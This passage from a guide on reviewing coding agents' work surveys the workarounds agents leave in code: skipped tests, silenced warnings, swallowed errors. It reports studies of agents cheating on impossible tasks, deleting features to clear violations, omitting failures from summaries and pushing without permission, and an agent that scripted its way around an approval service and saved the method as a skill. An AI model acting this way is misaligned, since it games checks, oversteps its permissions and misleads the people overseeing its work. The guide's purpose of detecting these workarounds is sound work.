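6. Hold unread changes for a few hours before they merge, limit how many can merge each day, and read a random tenth of them afterwards. Take a kind of change off the routine list if it causes a serious problem.

Under these rules, someone has to read the code for the pause feature, both because it changes billing and because the agent edited an existing test.

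Commercial tools can now enforce much of this. GitHub's Copilot gained the ability to approve pull requests in September 2026, according to Cornelißen's *Claude Ship* (2026), and Claude gained it in November. This was a quick reversal for Anthropic, which wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* in March that approval was "still a human call". Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that a team writes a policy file setting how many people must approve changes to each part of the repository and where Claude may approve them. If several rules cover a change, the strictest applies. Claude reads the policy from the main code, so a pull request shouldn't be able to loosen the rules for its own approval.

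The new tools also protect some of the files in step 2. According to Osmani's *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026), the command that opens and manages a pull request won't commit pending changes to Claude's instruction files or to the folder that holds GitHub's settings, so a developer has to commit those by hand.

Before adopting such rules, the team should check that it has time to follow them. Suppose that 15% of the hypothetical team's 18,700 lines a week are in sensitive areas, 35% are routine and the other 50% are ordinary code. Reading all the sensitive and ordinary code, plus a tenth of the routine code, would take about 43 hours a week, compared with 62 for reading everything. The team has only 28. To fit, it would have to classify about 61% of its code as routine and leave a lot of ordinary feature work unread. It could keep the stricter rules if each developer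 spent 4.3 hours a week on review, up from 2.8, or if the team merged about a third less code.

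## Finding the workarounds agents leave in code and tools

A person has to read the pause feature's code partly because the agent edited an existing test. The edit may be correct, since a new feature often changes what the old code should do, or it may be a workaround that leaves the real fault in place. A correct edit and a workaround can look identical in a diff, so it helps to know what agents tend to work around and what traces they leave.

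### Why agents work around obstacles

Agents usually stop when the automated checks pass. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark of how agents update tests after code changes, gives a mild example. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode all repaired three tests that a change had broken, but none updated another test that still passed even though it no longer matched the code's purpose. Codex ran the tests to find the broken ones, patched them, and stopped once everything passed and the tests covered enough of the code.

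Agents take worse shortcuts when they can't pass the checks properly. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated 37.5% of the time on coding problems with no legitimate solution, and 20.0% of the time when its instructions discouraged cheating. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, the rates were 45.0% and 37.5%. Few real tasks are impossible, but one can become so for an agent if the fault lies in something it can't repair.

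A broken tool can lead an agent to leave a workaround. Writing for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in May 2026, a maintainer who built a dashboard with two coding agents describes a test that passed only about 85% of the time. An agent that runs such a test five times during a task has a 56% chance of seeing at least one failure unrelated to its work. The maintainer spent three days tracing the fault to the timing of an animation, but an agent with a different task can skip the test with one line of code.

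Unclear instructions can also lead agents to take shortcuts. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted rule violations in 25 pull requests and told agents to fix any problems the changes introduced. The agents often removed the violation by deleting a file the pull request had added, along with the feature it contained. Claude Fable 5.1 removed features this way in 44 of 125 runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 31 and Haiku 4.5 in 13. The violation was gone in 80% of Fable's runs, but Fable had repaired it and kept the feature in only 45%. The agents could not compile code or run tests, which may have made deletion more likely.

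Sometimes the cause of a problem lies outside the agent's task. In one user account in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a developer let an agent edit only one folder and asked it to adjust a logging setting. The agent suggested changing a global configuration file outside that folder. The suggestion was reasonable because the developer could refuse it. If the agent had instead written a second logging system inside the folder, the request would have looked finished.

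### When a workaround is sensible

Developers use workarounds all the time, and many are good decisions. For example, an urgent repair shouldn't wait three days while someone fixes an animation test. In a sensible workaround, the author identifies the obstacle, explains why they didn't fix it, and makes the problem easy to return to later.

*AgenticTyper* (2026) uses agents to add type checks to old JavaScript projects. These checks catch mistakes such as treating text as a number. When an agent can't resolve a type error without changing what the program does, it inserts a comment that silences the error. The comment marks real bugs for a person to review or, if the code is valid but the checker can't express it, explains why. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) similarly has an agent decide whether a warning is a false positive before silencing it. But one of its methods, the comment `//NOSONAR`, silences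 every warning on the line, including any correct ones that a later edit triggers.

An agent can also disclose a problem in words that make it sound harmless. In a test from its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic asked models to add a median to a script that analysed users' ages. Two of the 42 records had no age, and the script counted them as 0. Opus 4.8 corrected this, explained that it had gone slightly beyond the request, and said how to undo the change. Mythos 5 also noticed the problem, but kept the zeros to stay consistent with what it called a "convention". It did mention that they lowered both the mean and the median. The script reported a mean age of 35.24, but the mean of the 40 known ages is 37. A hurried reader might well accept the zeros as a convention, but would probably question them if Mythos 5 had called them an error.

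### How workarounds look in a diff

Most workarounds also have an innocent explanation, so a reader can't reject them on sight.

| Workaround | What the diff shows | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped or weakened test | A skip marker, a missing assertion, or a new expected value | The requirement changed |
| Silenced warning | A comment such as `# type: ignore` | The warning is a false positive |
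| Hidden error | Code that catches every error and does nothing | The step is optional, such as sending usage statistics |
| Invented fallback data | A default such as 0, an empty list or today's date | The default is a real business rule |
| Loosened build setting | A lower threshold, an excluded folder, or a check that no longer blocks merges | A tool upgrade changed what the check reports |
| Duplicate helper | A tidy new function, with no sign of the old one | The old function does a different job |

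Some weakened tests show none of the signs in the first row. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes how to train a small coding agent, lists as one shortcut a new test "whose assertion is logically incapable of failing". An agent can also replace part of the system with a mock, a stand-in that returns a prepared answer. Mocks are often useful, for example to avoid charging real credit cards during tests, but a billing test whose mock always reports success can't show what happens when a payment fails. Some projects store a program's expected output in files and compare new output against them. If an agent regenerates those files after introducing a bug, the faulty output becomes the expected result.

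*FrogNano* also warns against fixes that apply only to the reported case. In its example, a mathematics library fails on matrices with five or more rows, and the patch sends matrices of that size to a different method. The reported problem disappears, but the original method is still faulty. A special case can be the right fix, for example if a bug occurs with only one type of database.

A duplicate helper may be the hardest workaround to notice, because the diff doesn't show the function it duplicates. For example, one version of the pause feature had a separate "paused" flag. To object to it, a reader had to know that an account status already existed and ask why the invoice job didn't use it.

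### Changes that no diff shows

An agent with access to a developer's computer can also leave workarounds outside the repository. It might install a missing package by hand, change a setting in the developer's home folder, or put a password in a local file excluded from the repository. The code then works on that computer but fails on a colleague's. Someone may also mistake an abandoned attempt on a leftover branch for current work. One user in *Babysitting AI Agents* asked for a few small refactors, and the agent committed and pushed them without permission, overwriting a branch the user had been keeping clean for a pull request.

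Workarounds outside the code can also affect later sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes an agent that hit an outage in the service that approves its commands. It wrote a script to run commands during future outages and saved the method as a skill, a file of instructions that agents can reuse. Anthropic found this and similar behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, but one saved skill can influence many later tasks.

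The simplest way to find such changes is to build and test the project on a fresh machine, using only what the repository contains. Cloud checks often do this already, and if the project works on the developer's computer but fails there, a package or setting is probably missing. A fresh build won't reveal leftover branches or an altered shared database. For those, the team can list branches and installed packages before and after the agent's work, and compare the database's structure with the scripts meant to create it. It can also run agents in containers, isolated environments that it deletes afterwards, so that local changes disappear unless someone deliberately adds them to the repository.

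### Why teams miss them

A reader of the pull request page has little reason for suspicion because the checks pass, but often those checks never ran the new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 agent pull requests in Java and Python from the AIDev dataset. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the project's existing tests ran none of the changed lines. The agents' own tests add limited protection. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software in stages, when the agent's own test passed at the end of a stage, the hidden tests for the new feature also passed only 52.7% of the time.

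A check can pass without checking anything. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a production system for AI agents whose audit reported "all invariants hold" because its summary counted failed checks but ignored crashed ones. Later, 67 checks in the same system ran an empty piece of code for months because their instructions were in the wrong field. The problem surfaced only when someone deliberately broke a rule to test a new check and the check still passed.

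Once the team merges a workaround, agents may treat it as part of the design. In *FeatureArc*, agents did not notice their earlier errors 94.9% of the time after a failed stage. An agent that finds twenty functions returning an empty list on failure will probably write the twenty-first the same way, and a reviewer who compares it with the surrounding code will find it consistent. Mythos 5 similarly kept the zeros in the age data.

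### Agentic entropy

*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) uses the term "agentic entropy" for the gradual drift that occurs when agents make changes that are correct locally but weaken the system's overall design. The accumulated damage is agentic technical debt. As it grows, people understand the system less and are less likely to notice the next departure from its design.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent removes an old workaround instead of adding a new one. Old systems often contain "ugly" code, such as a delay or an apparently redundant check, that handles a rare problem nobody documented. The agent tidies this code away, the tests pass, and the software later fails in production. Suppose the subscription company's billing code waits two seconds before checking a payment, because the provider sometimes takes a moment to record it. An agent removes the wait to make billing faster. The tests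 still pass because they use a mock provider that answers instantly, but some customers now get a message that their payment failed.

In the longer example from *Beyond the 'Diff'*, all of a web application's database access must go through one module. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue with a cache, a temporary store of recent results. The agent fills the cache by querying the database directly from another part of the program. Pages load faster, the tests pass, and the diff shows only an import and an ordinary query. To catch such changes, the paper proposes giving the agent machine-readable design rules, recording its reasoning and actions, and showing both in a graph that highlights conflicts with the rules.

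The paper is conceptual and doesn't test this system, but Wynter's experiment supports the part about explicit rules. Agents had to repair violations of architectural and process rules, such as one layer of a program importing code from another. Working alone, they made between 5 and 19 repairs in 45 runs, depending on the model. When an external checker reported each violation's location and the goal of the repair, they made between 35 and 45. The difference is large, although Wynter's company sells the checker and the counts may include repairs that don't compile.

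A rule can't protect the two-second wait if nobody remembers why the wait exists, but reviewers can still read the deleted lines first. A change that adds 600 lines may remove only 30, and it's worth asking about any removal that the task doesn't explain. A comment explaining the wait, and a mock that sometimes responds late, would protect the wait from the next agent.

### How often agents alter checks

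Studies of real repositories don't show agents deleting tests on a large scale. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) analysed 1.2 million commits from 2025. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' fixes for performance problems with an older sample of human fixes. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave four agents tasks that called for new tests and screened each step for signs of tampering.

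| Source | Measure | Agents | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hora and Robbes | Commits that changed test files | 23% of 48,563 | 13% |
| Hora and Robbes | Test-changing commits that added mocks | 36% | 26% |
| *Merged, Not Measured* | Performance fixes that changed test files | 37% of 1,259 | 15% of 570 |
| *Merged, Not Measured* | Test-changing fixes that mainly removed tests | 3 of 472 | – |
| *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* | Steps that changed test files | 445 of 504 | – |
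| *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* | Steps that added a skip marker | 0 of 504 | – |

Agents change tests more often than people do, but mostly by adding new ones. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared pull requests within the same repositories and found that those written with agents were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely than human ones to add a test, 5 to 8 points less likely to modify an existing test, and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete one. This is good evidence against the fear that agents routinely remove tests to get their work merged. It is weaker evidence about test quality, because a test whose mock makes it too easy to pass still counts as an addition.

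Hidden errors look more common than skipped tests. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) ran code-quality checks on 302,579 AI-written commits and found that 9.1% introduced at least one problem. The 484,366 problems included 41,374 cases of broad exception handling, which catches many kinds of error at once. Some of these will be harmless, because a program may catch errors broadly to log them and carry on.

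*AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined 387 agent pull requests that changed 945 build files. The problems agents introduced were mainly outdated dependencies, missing error handling and passwords written into the files, though agents also removed some existing problems. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined files that configure servers and access rights. Of the pull requests by agents that didn't disclose their involvement, 14.2% broadened permissions. The rate for people appeared lower, but the study didn't establish a reliable difference.

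### How often agents overstate their success

AI developers' own reports suggest that outright false claims by models are rare and becoming rarer. In its September report, Anthropic used a classifier to count training episodes in which a model's final account contradicted what it had done. On shared tasks, the rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The true rates are probably higher because the classifier flags only clear cases. The count may also miss summaries that leave out a skipped test, since they don't necessarily contradict what the model did.

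For its June report, Anthropic gave models transcripts of coding work with obvious failures, such as failing tests or missing features, and asked them to summarise it. Earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time. This rate is much higher than in ordinary work because Anthropic chose transcripts in which the original model had misled its user. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reads the results as omission rates of 4.6% for the June model and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

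*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a smaller test of several companies' agents, which compared their final messages with their command logs. It looked for agents that claimed tests had passed without running any, didn't mention a destructive command they had run, or edited files and said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most of the 14 configurations never did. With only 18 runs each, the ranking could easily change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

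Asking the agent directly helps. In another of Anthropic's June tests, models came across leaked answers, and the vast majority of those that used them admitted it when asked in a follow-up message. They were less likely to mention it unprompted if their instructions had described using such answers as "cheating". A developer may therefore learn more by asking "Which tests did you change or skip, and which errors did you silence?" than by asking whether the agent cheated. The answer still needs checking, because Mythos 5 failed to report leaked information in about a quarter of episodes even when instructed to.

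### Three lines in a 600-line change

Suppose the pause feature passes every check but contains these three lines, in different files:

```
invoice_id = latest_invoice(customer).id  # type: ignore
except Exception: pass
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="flaky")
```

An agent left three workarounds in a billing program, all stemming from one problem. When a customer pauses their subscription, the program looks up their latest invoice and asks the payment provider to stop the next charge. The type checker warned that a new customer has no invoice, and the agent silenced the warning. The program then crashed for new customers, so the agent made the code ignore every error at that step. This broke an existing test, which checks that customers see a message if the payment provider refuses a request. The agent called the test flaky and skipped it.

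Every pause now appears to succeed. If the provider refuses to stop the charge, the customer sees a paused account and still pays. A correct fix would have handled customers without invoices in about two lines. The agent reported that all tests pass, but this is true only of the tests that ran.

A small script can expose the three lines by counting the same things in the main code and on the agent's branch:

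| Count | Main code | Agent's branch |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that passed | 1,212 | 1,219 |
| Skipped tests | 11 | 12 |
| Silenced warnings | 140 | 141 |
| Places that ignore every error | 23 | 24 |

The agent added eight tests, but the number that passed rose by only seven. The script should list the new lines as well as the totals, because the total doesn't change if an agent removes one skip marker and adds another. It should also run from the main branch, so that the pull request can't alter it. Counting deleted files would catch the shortcut in Wynter's experiment. Sonnet 5.5 removed features in 2 of 125 runs when the external checker also reported deleted files, compared with 29 when it didn't.

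Requiring approval for edits to existing tests would catch the skip marker but not the other two lines, which are in ordinary feature code. The team can enforce this requirement before an edit happens by using hooks, which are commands that run at fixed points in the agent's work. Many coding agents support hooks, according to *YUL* (2026), a paper on securing the packages that agents install. A hook can block an edit to a test file or the installation of a package, and the agent receives a message explaining why. The hook has to cover shell commands as well as the agent's editing tool, since either can change a file.

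The reader then needs to find out whether the skipped test matters. One of the screens in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* ran the original tests against the agent's code. Here, the original test fails and leads the reader to the ignored error. The reader can easily check the agent's claim that the test was flaky by running the test 20 times on the main code. A test that passes 85% of the time has only a 4% chance of passing all 20 runs, so 20 passes would make the claim doubtful.

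New tests need a different check, because they have no earlier version. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a codebase written entirely by AI, describes breaking the code, confirming that the test fails, and then restoring the code. Agents can do this themselves, but they don't seem to check their tests much by default. *FeatureArc* examined 321 cases and found only 23 in which agents ran a new test on the old code to confirm that it failed.

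### The cost of false alarms

Most edits to tests are legitimate, so a broad approval rule creates a lot of work. Suppose the hypothetical team's 18,700 lines a week arrive in 200 changes, and each alert takes five minutes to check. Suppose also that 23% to 37% of the changes touch a test file, as in the two studies above. A rule covering every test file would then produce 46 to 74 alerts a week and take about four to six of the 28 hours the team has for all its reviewing. About 45% of the test-changing fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* modified or removed existing tests. A rule limited to those edits would produce about 33 alerts a week at the higher rate and take less than three hours.

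Counting suspicious lines should cost even less. If the script flags 20 changes a week and two contain a real problem, the team spends 100 minutes checking them, or 50 minutes per problem found. At the earlier figure of $90 an hour, that is $75 per problem, much less than most billing errors cost. People should also pay more attention to alerts when one in ten finds a real problem than to permission prompts when one in 500 involves a dangerous command. These numbers are guesses, so a team should record how many alerts find real problems and drop the patterns that never do.

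A person should decide whether each alert points to a real problem before the team sends it back to the agent to fix. When Wynter asked agents working alone to review changes that contained no defect, they usually edited the code anyway. An agent told to remove a justified `# type: ignore` might likewise rewrite working code to satisfy the type checker.

If it is, the CNCF maintainer recommends asking the agent "Why didn't you catch this?" instead of telling it to fix the bug. In the maintainer's experience, the agent then tends to analyze the cause and write a new test or rule that prevents similar failures. For the pause feature, that might be a test with a mock payment provider that refuses the request.

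## Keeping a working understanding of the system

A team can remove every workaround from its agents' changes and still not know how its billing works. The changes for pauses, refunds and discounts may each be sound when they are merged, but someone will eventually have to change billing again and will need to know how the parts fit together.

### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

A design shortcut creates technical debt when it saves time now but makes the software harder to change later. In February 2026, Margaret-Anne Storey, a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria, argued that agents make another kind of debt, cognitive debt, more dangerous. Developers have cognitive debt when they no longer know what the program should do, how it does it, or how to change it. A team can have a lot of it even if the code is clean. Storey builds on Naur's view that a program is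 a theory in its programmers' minds, and adds that the theory is usually divided among many people.

Storey gives the example of a student team in an entrepreneurship course. By week seven or eight, the students couldn't make even simple changes to their product without breaking something unexpected. They blamed messy code, but when Storey talked it through with them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system should work together.

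Storey doesn't say how much of the code came from AI, and she accepts that the code may also have been messy. The story illustrates cognitive debt well, but it doesn't show that agents caused the debt.

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Storey adds a third debt, intent debt. She explains in *Cognitive debt*, a newsletter article based on her posts, that this is the loss of recorded reasons that developers and agents need to change a system safely. The pause feature could have all three debts. The separate "paused" flag beside the existing account status is technical debt. If nobody remembers that the invoice job reads the flag while the support tool sets the status, the team has cognitive debt. The missing reason for the 90-day limit is intent debt. Even if a developer remembered the reason, an agent working from the repository wouldn't have it.

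*Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) uses its title as another name for cognitive debt and retells the story of the student team. But Osmani defines the term as the gap between how much code exists and how much of it anyone understands, so every unread line adds to the debt. Storey defines cognitive debt by whether the team shares enough understanding to change the system safely. A thousand unread lines of simple formatting code would add a lot to the debt as Osmani defines it, but very little as Storey does. Her definition is more useful to a team that can't read everything, because it allows some code to matter more than the rest.

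### What people understand after working with AI

The best-known experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), tested how well developers learned a new library. It gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two small tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted developers scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and the gap was widest on debugging questions. They did not complete the tasks significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin did this work at Anthropic, which sells coding agents and had no commercial reason to want this result.

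How people used the assistant may matter more than whether they had one. Anthropic's summary groups the assisted developers into six patterns of use, each with two to seven people. Weighted by group size, the three patterns that involved asking for explanations or about concepts averaged about 69% on the quiz, roughly the same as the developers without AI (67%). The three that relied on AI to write or debug the code averaged about 33%. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions may already have been keener to learn.

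Knowing a library is different from knowing your own program. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a browser game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to put the code together themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about what their code contained and how it worked, without being able to see the full code. The agent users had built better games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions.

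Careful review helped only partly. The seven agent users who accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who accepted edits automatically. But the careful reviewers already knew more about web development, and they still scored below the average chatbot user.

All the students then added features to their games without the agent. Those who had used the agent earlier did slightly better, but they did worse once Balepur and colleagues accounted for the quality of each student's first version. Good code seems to have made up for weak understanding, at least for three small additions to a small game.

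In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and professional developers each wrote one Java method alone and another with a chatbot. The researchers then asked them to find errors planted in both methods and in a third they had never seen.

| | Own code | Code written with the chatbot | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|---|
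| Average time to write it | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

Participants understood code they wrote with the chatbot slightly less well than code they wrote themselves, but much better than a stranger's code. The difference in time taken to find each error between their own code and the chatbot-assisted code was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). Memory explains some of this difference, since participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in the method they wrote themselves and 34% in the one they wrote with the chatbot. Participants who copied more of the chatbot's code, and more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each error.

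Some experiments found no loss of comprehension. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), people using GitHub Copilot on existing code worked faster and passed more tests, but showed no detectable improvement in comprehension. Oertel and colleagues also cite a 21-person study by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a possible remedy in September. The tool draws a map of what the parts of a program do and how they connect, and updates it as the agent works. Sixteen developers used the same agent to make three successive changes to Python-Markdown, a program that converts formatted text. Eight of them also had the map. Afterwards, all sixteen answered questions and could look through the project as they did so.

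Participants with the map scored a median of 6.0 out of 16 on questions about the features they had just built, and those without it scored 5.5. The groups were so small that the result is compatible with a substantial effect in either direction. Participants with the map earned more of their points for explaining relationships between parts (37 of 44, against 27 of 44) and fewer for locating code. They also kept roughly the same pace on later tasks, while the others slowed by a median of 4.5 minutes. Chou and colleagues had not planned to test that difference, so it needs replication.

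Both groups scored low, although all 48 attempts had passed their tests. All eight developers with the map admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. Participants could paste each task straight into the agent, so they had little need to understand the program.

Together, the experiments support the view that people learn less about code when AI writes more of it. They measured learning within single sessions, mostly on small programs, and many participants were students. Storey's argument is about what happens to teams over months, and none of the experiments followed a team for that long.

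### Understanding that teams put off on purpose

People who work with agents every day describe losing understanding over a longer period. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (July 2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build coding agents, most of whom also use agents in their own work. Some knowingly accepted code they didn't understand because it worked and they were under pressure to deliver. "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," one said, adding that they had no choice but to carry on. Another said that you eventually suffer for it yourself, because when you want to restructure the code you have no way to begin. A third said that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up on reading them.

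Osmani thinks comprehension debt usually builds up without anyone deciding to take it on, but Lyu and colleagues' interviewees took it on deliberately. Both probably happen. Deliberate debt should be easier to manage, since the team can note which code it chose not to study. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' discussions, reports that gaps in understanding surface when someone has to change or explain the code. Without a note, the team may not learn of the gaps until then.

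Lyu and colleagues then surveyed 80 other people who build agents. Handing maintenance back to the agents was the least popular of the 12 practices they asked about, with 53.9% rating it effective. A larger share, 67.1%, rated it effective to keep the specifications and tests needed to regenerate the software and treat the code itself as replaceable. These ratings are opinions, and the interviews can't show how common deferral is. Still, one might expect people who build agents for a living to trust them with maintenance more than these respondents did.

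### The case for understanding less

In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Haldar objects to the word "debt" because it makes losing understanding of the code sound like a mistake. People take out mortgages to buy houses decades before they could pay cash, and businesses borrow to grow. A start-up that doesn't yet know what customers want is often right to write messy code, because it may throw most of it away. Haldar, who has worked as an engineer and an engineering manager, thinks teams can likewise accept some loss of understanding in return for other benefits. In Haldar's view, they should treat this loss as leverage, which increases both gains and losses, and ask what risk they are taking.

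Haldar also argues that programming has always advanced by letting people forget things. Programmers stopped thinking about machine instructions when compilers became reliable, and stopped managing memory by hand when software could do it for them. Nobody can write an app while keeping the operating system, the processor and quantum mechanics in mind. Forgetting the lower layers leaves room for a theory of the higher ones. He therefore wants people to understand the right layer, at the right time, in enough detail for the decision they face.

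Haldar doesn't think agents can be trusted the way compilers are, except for some kinds of app. Agents still make mistakes, so people have to supervise them, and he cites Bainbridge on how badly people do that. He thinks the danger comes from automation that is almost good enough, because it distances people from the code before they can safely trust it.

InfoQ reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the Claude Code team's code and that nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. The team's falling revert rate suggests that it is managing without one, but code owners still read every change to the core, so only the parts where mistakes matter least go unread.

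Storey also accepts that no one person has ever needed to understand a whole system. A large team needs enough understanding, spread among its members, to make changes safely and coordinate its work. She thinks the gap in understanding can now grow faster and be harder to notice. A complete mental model is therefore the wrong standard for judging the Claude Code team. A more informative test would be whether each important part of the system still has people who can explain it.

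Agents can also explain code on request, so a team could put off learning about a part of the system until it needs to. Willison (2026) suggests interactive explanations for this, and shares a tip from Nathan Baschez, who asks the model for a technical plan for its own use and an entertaining essay to build his intuition. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two developers who generated code first and asked about it afterwards averaged 86% on the quiz, the highest of any pattern. The approach is plausible, but two developers are too few to show that it works.

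An agent can't explain what nobody recorded. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that some project knowledge passes only by word of mouth, and that the model, unlike a developer, can't ask a colleague why the code is the way it is.

Willison tested the hands-off approach on his own projects by prompting for entire features and not reviewing the code. It worked surprisingly well, but he found himself "getting lost in my own projects" and eventually struggled to decide what to do with them next. Mario Zechner, who created the agent framework Pi, responds to the same problem by telling developers to generate only as much code each day as they can review, and to write the architecture by hand. Willison agrees that discipline is needed, but isn't convinced that writing by hand is the best way to achieve it.

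Oertel and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of the leverage argument. The chatbot saved about 10 minutes of writing and added 30 seconds to the later search for errors. At that rate, a developer would have to return to the code about 20 times to lose the time saved. Haldar's trade looks excellent for a single method, although people also missed more of the errors. The calculation is weak evidence about a large system, where someone may have to understand fifty unfamiliar methods to fix one fault.

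The comparison with compilers is less convincing. A programmer can forget the machine code because the language defines what the program will do. Code doesn't become an abstraction just because nobody has read it, and the 90-day limit still affects customers directly. A team could safely forget how account pausing works if it documented and tested what the rest of the system can rely on pausing to do, but someone would first have to understand the feature well enough to do that.

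### How much understanding a task needs

In a mid-2026 talk, Geoffrey Litt argued that developers need to understand code deeply enough to keep contributing ideas as the agent works, which takes "a rich set of concepts" about the project. Willison summarises this standard as "understand to participate". A developer without those concepts can still approve or reject what the agent offers, but has little to suggest.

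Under this standard, what a developer needs to know depends on the task. To direct an agent that is adding a way to pause accounts, she needs to know what the company means by "paused", that accounts already have a status, and that billing and the support tool depend on that status. She can then ask the agent to add "paused" as another status without knowing any function names.

Repairing a system takes more understanding of how it works. Suppose a paused customer receives a bill, and the agent blames a time-zone error in the invoice job. The developer has to judge whether that error explains the bill. If she knows that the program records pauses in two places, she will ask which one the support worker's tool changed, and the agent can find the exact lines for her.

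Refusing a change may take the most understanding, because the reason to refuse often isn't in the code. If an agent proposes removing a two-second wait from the billing system, only someone who remembers why the wait exists has grounds to refuse.

It is worth remembering how the parts of important code relate, what constrains them and why the code is the way it is, even if people forget the details. Chou and colleagues make a similar point about their results. A developer can search for code whose location they have forgotten, but may have to read many files to work out how the parts fit together. None of the experiments tested whether people could recognise a plausible change that they should reject.

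Developers need hardly any of this knowledge for some code. If a feature just fetches and displays data, Willison thinks a developer can try it, guess how it works and glance at the code to make sure. He is much more worried about developers no longer understanding how the core of an application works.

### How a team can check itself

Storey lists some warning signs: people hesitate to make changes because they fear unintended consequences, they depend on what one or two colleagues know, and they increasingly feel that the system is a black box. A team can ask about these in a meeting. Self-ratings are also useful. In Oertel and colleagues' study, participants spent about 20% less time per error found for each extra point they gave their understanding of their code on a five-point scale. But 18 of 33 gave their own code and the chatbot-assisted code the same rating, so ratings are better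 for choosing what to test than for replacing a test.

For the parts that matter, two people can each try the following without an agent:

| Check | Example for account pausing | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a change | What happens on billing day to a paused customer with an unpaid invoice? | The two people give different answers, or can only repeat the agent's summary |
| Predict the effect of an edit | If someone removes the "paused" flag, what else stops working? | They make the edit on a copy and something else breaks |
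| Time a diagnosis | Someone plants a fault on a copy, and a paused customer gets a bill. What caused it? | It takes far longer than a similar fault in code they know |

Explaining the code is the practice with the best evidence. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), some novices had to explain the AI's code before they could continue. Their programs worked as well as those of a group that used the same model without having to explain its code, but their success rate in a later repair task was 38 percentage points higher. This shows that having to explain code can improve understanding, at least for beginners, but not that a good explanation in a meeting predicts how well an experienced developer will handle an outage.

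The team can easily check a prediction by making the edit and seeing what happens. The questions need to cover effects beyond the edited lines, because someone who can read a snippet can often work out what it does without knowing the rest of the program. Balepur and colleagues asked their students how changing a short piece of their code would affect the website, and this was the only one of four question types on which the agent users did not do clearly worse.

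Some faults are harder to find than others, so a team should compare a timed diagnosis with how long the same developer takes to find a similar fault in code she knows well. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, an error in unfamiliar code took 2.7 times as long to find as one in the participant's own code, and an error in chatbot-assisted code took 1.3 times as long. If a developer takes nearly three times as long in billing, she is working as if the code were unfamiliar to her. Those ratios come from single methods, so they are only a rough guide. Luck can also affect any one diagnosis, so a team should try several faults before drawing conclusions.

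Repeating the diagnosis with an agent is also useful. If people who did badly alone can find the cause quickly with the agent's help, and can say why its explanation is right, the team has some evidence that its members can wait to learn how code works until they need to, and then ask the agent. If they accept a wrong explanation, the team can't rely on that approach. The exercise would test Haldar's argument on the team's own code, which is more relevant to the team than the Claude Code developers' experience.

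An hour a month from two people would take less than 2% of the hypothetical ten-person team's review time. The results should stay out of performance reviews, or people will prepare for the questions and hide what they don't know.

### Recovering a part that nobody understands

If the checks go badly, the team has to rebuild its knowledge, and there is little research on how to do that. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) notes that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom. The fullest account of recovering from it is a follow-up post by Storey, who draws on discussions with practitioners and gives no measurements. She argues that a team has to recover its knowledge of what it intended, why it made its decisions, what the main constraints are, and how the design allows for change. That knowledge is spread across people, documents, tests, conversations and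 tools, so tidying the code isn't enough.

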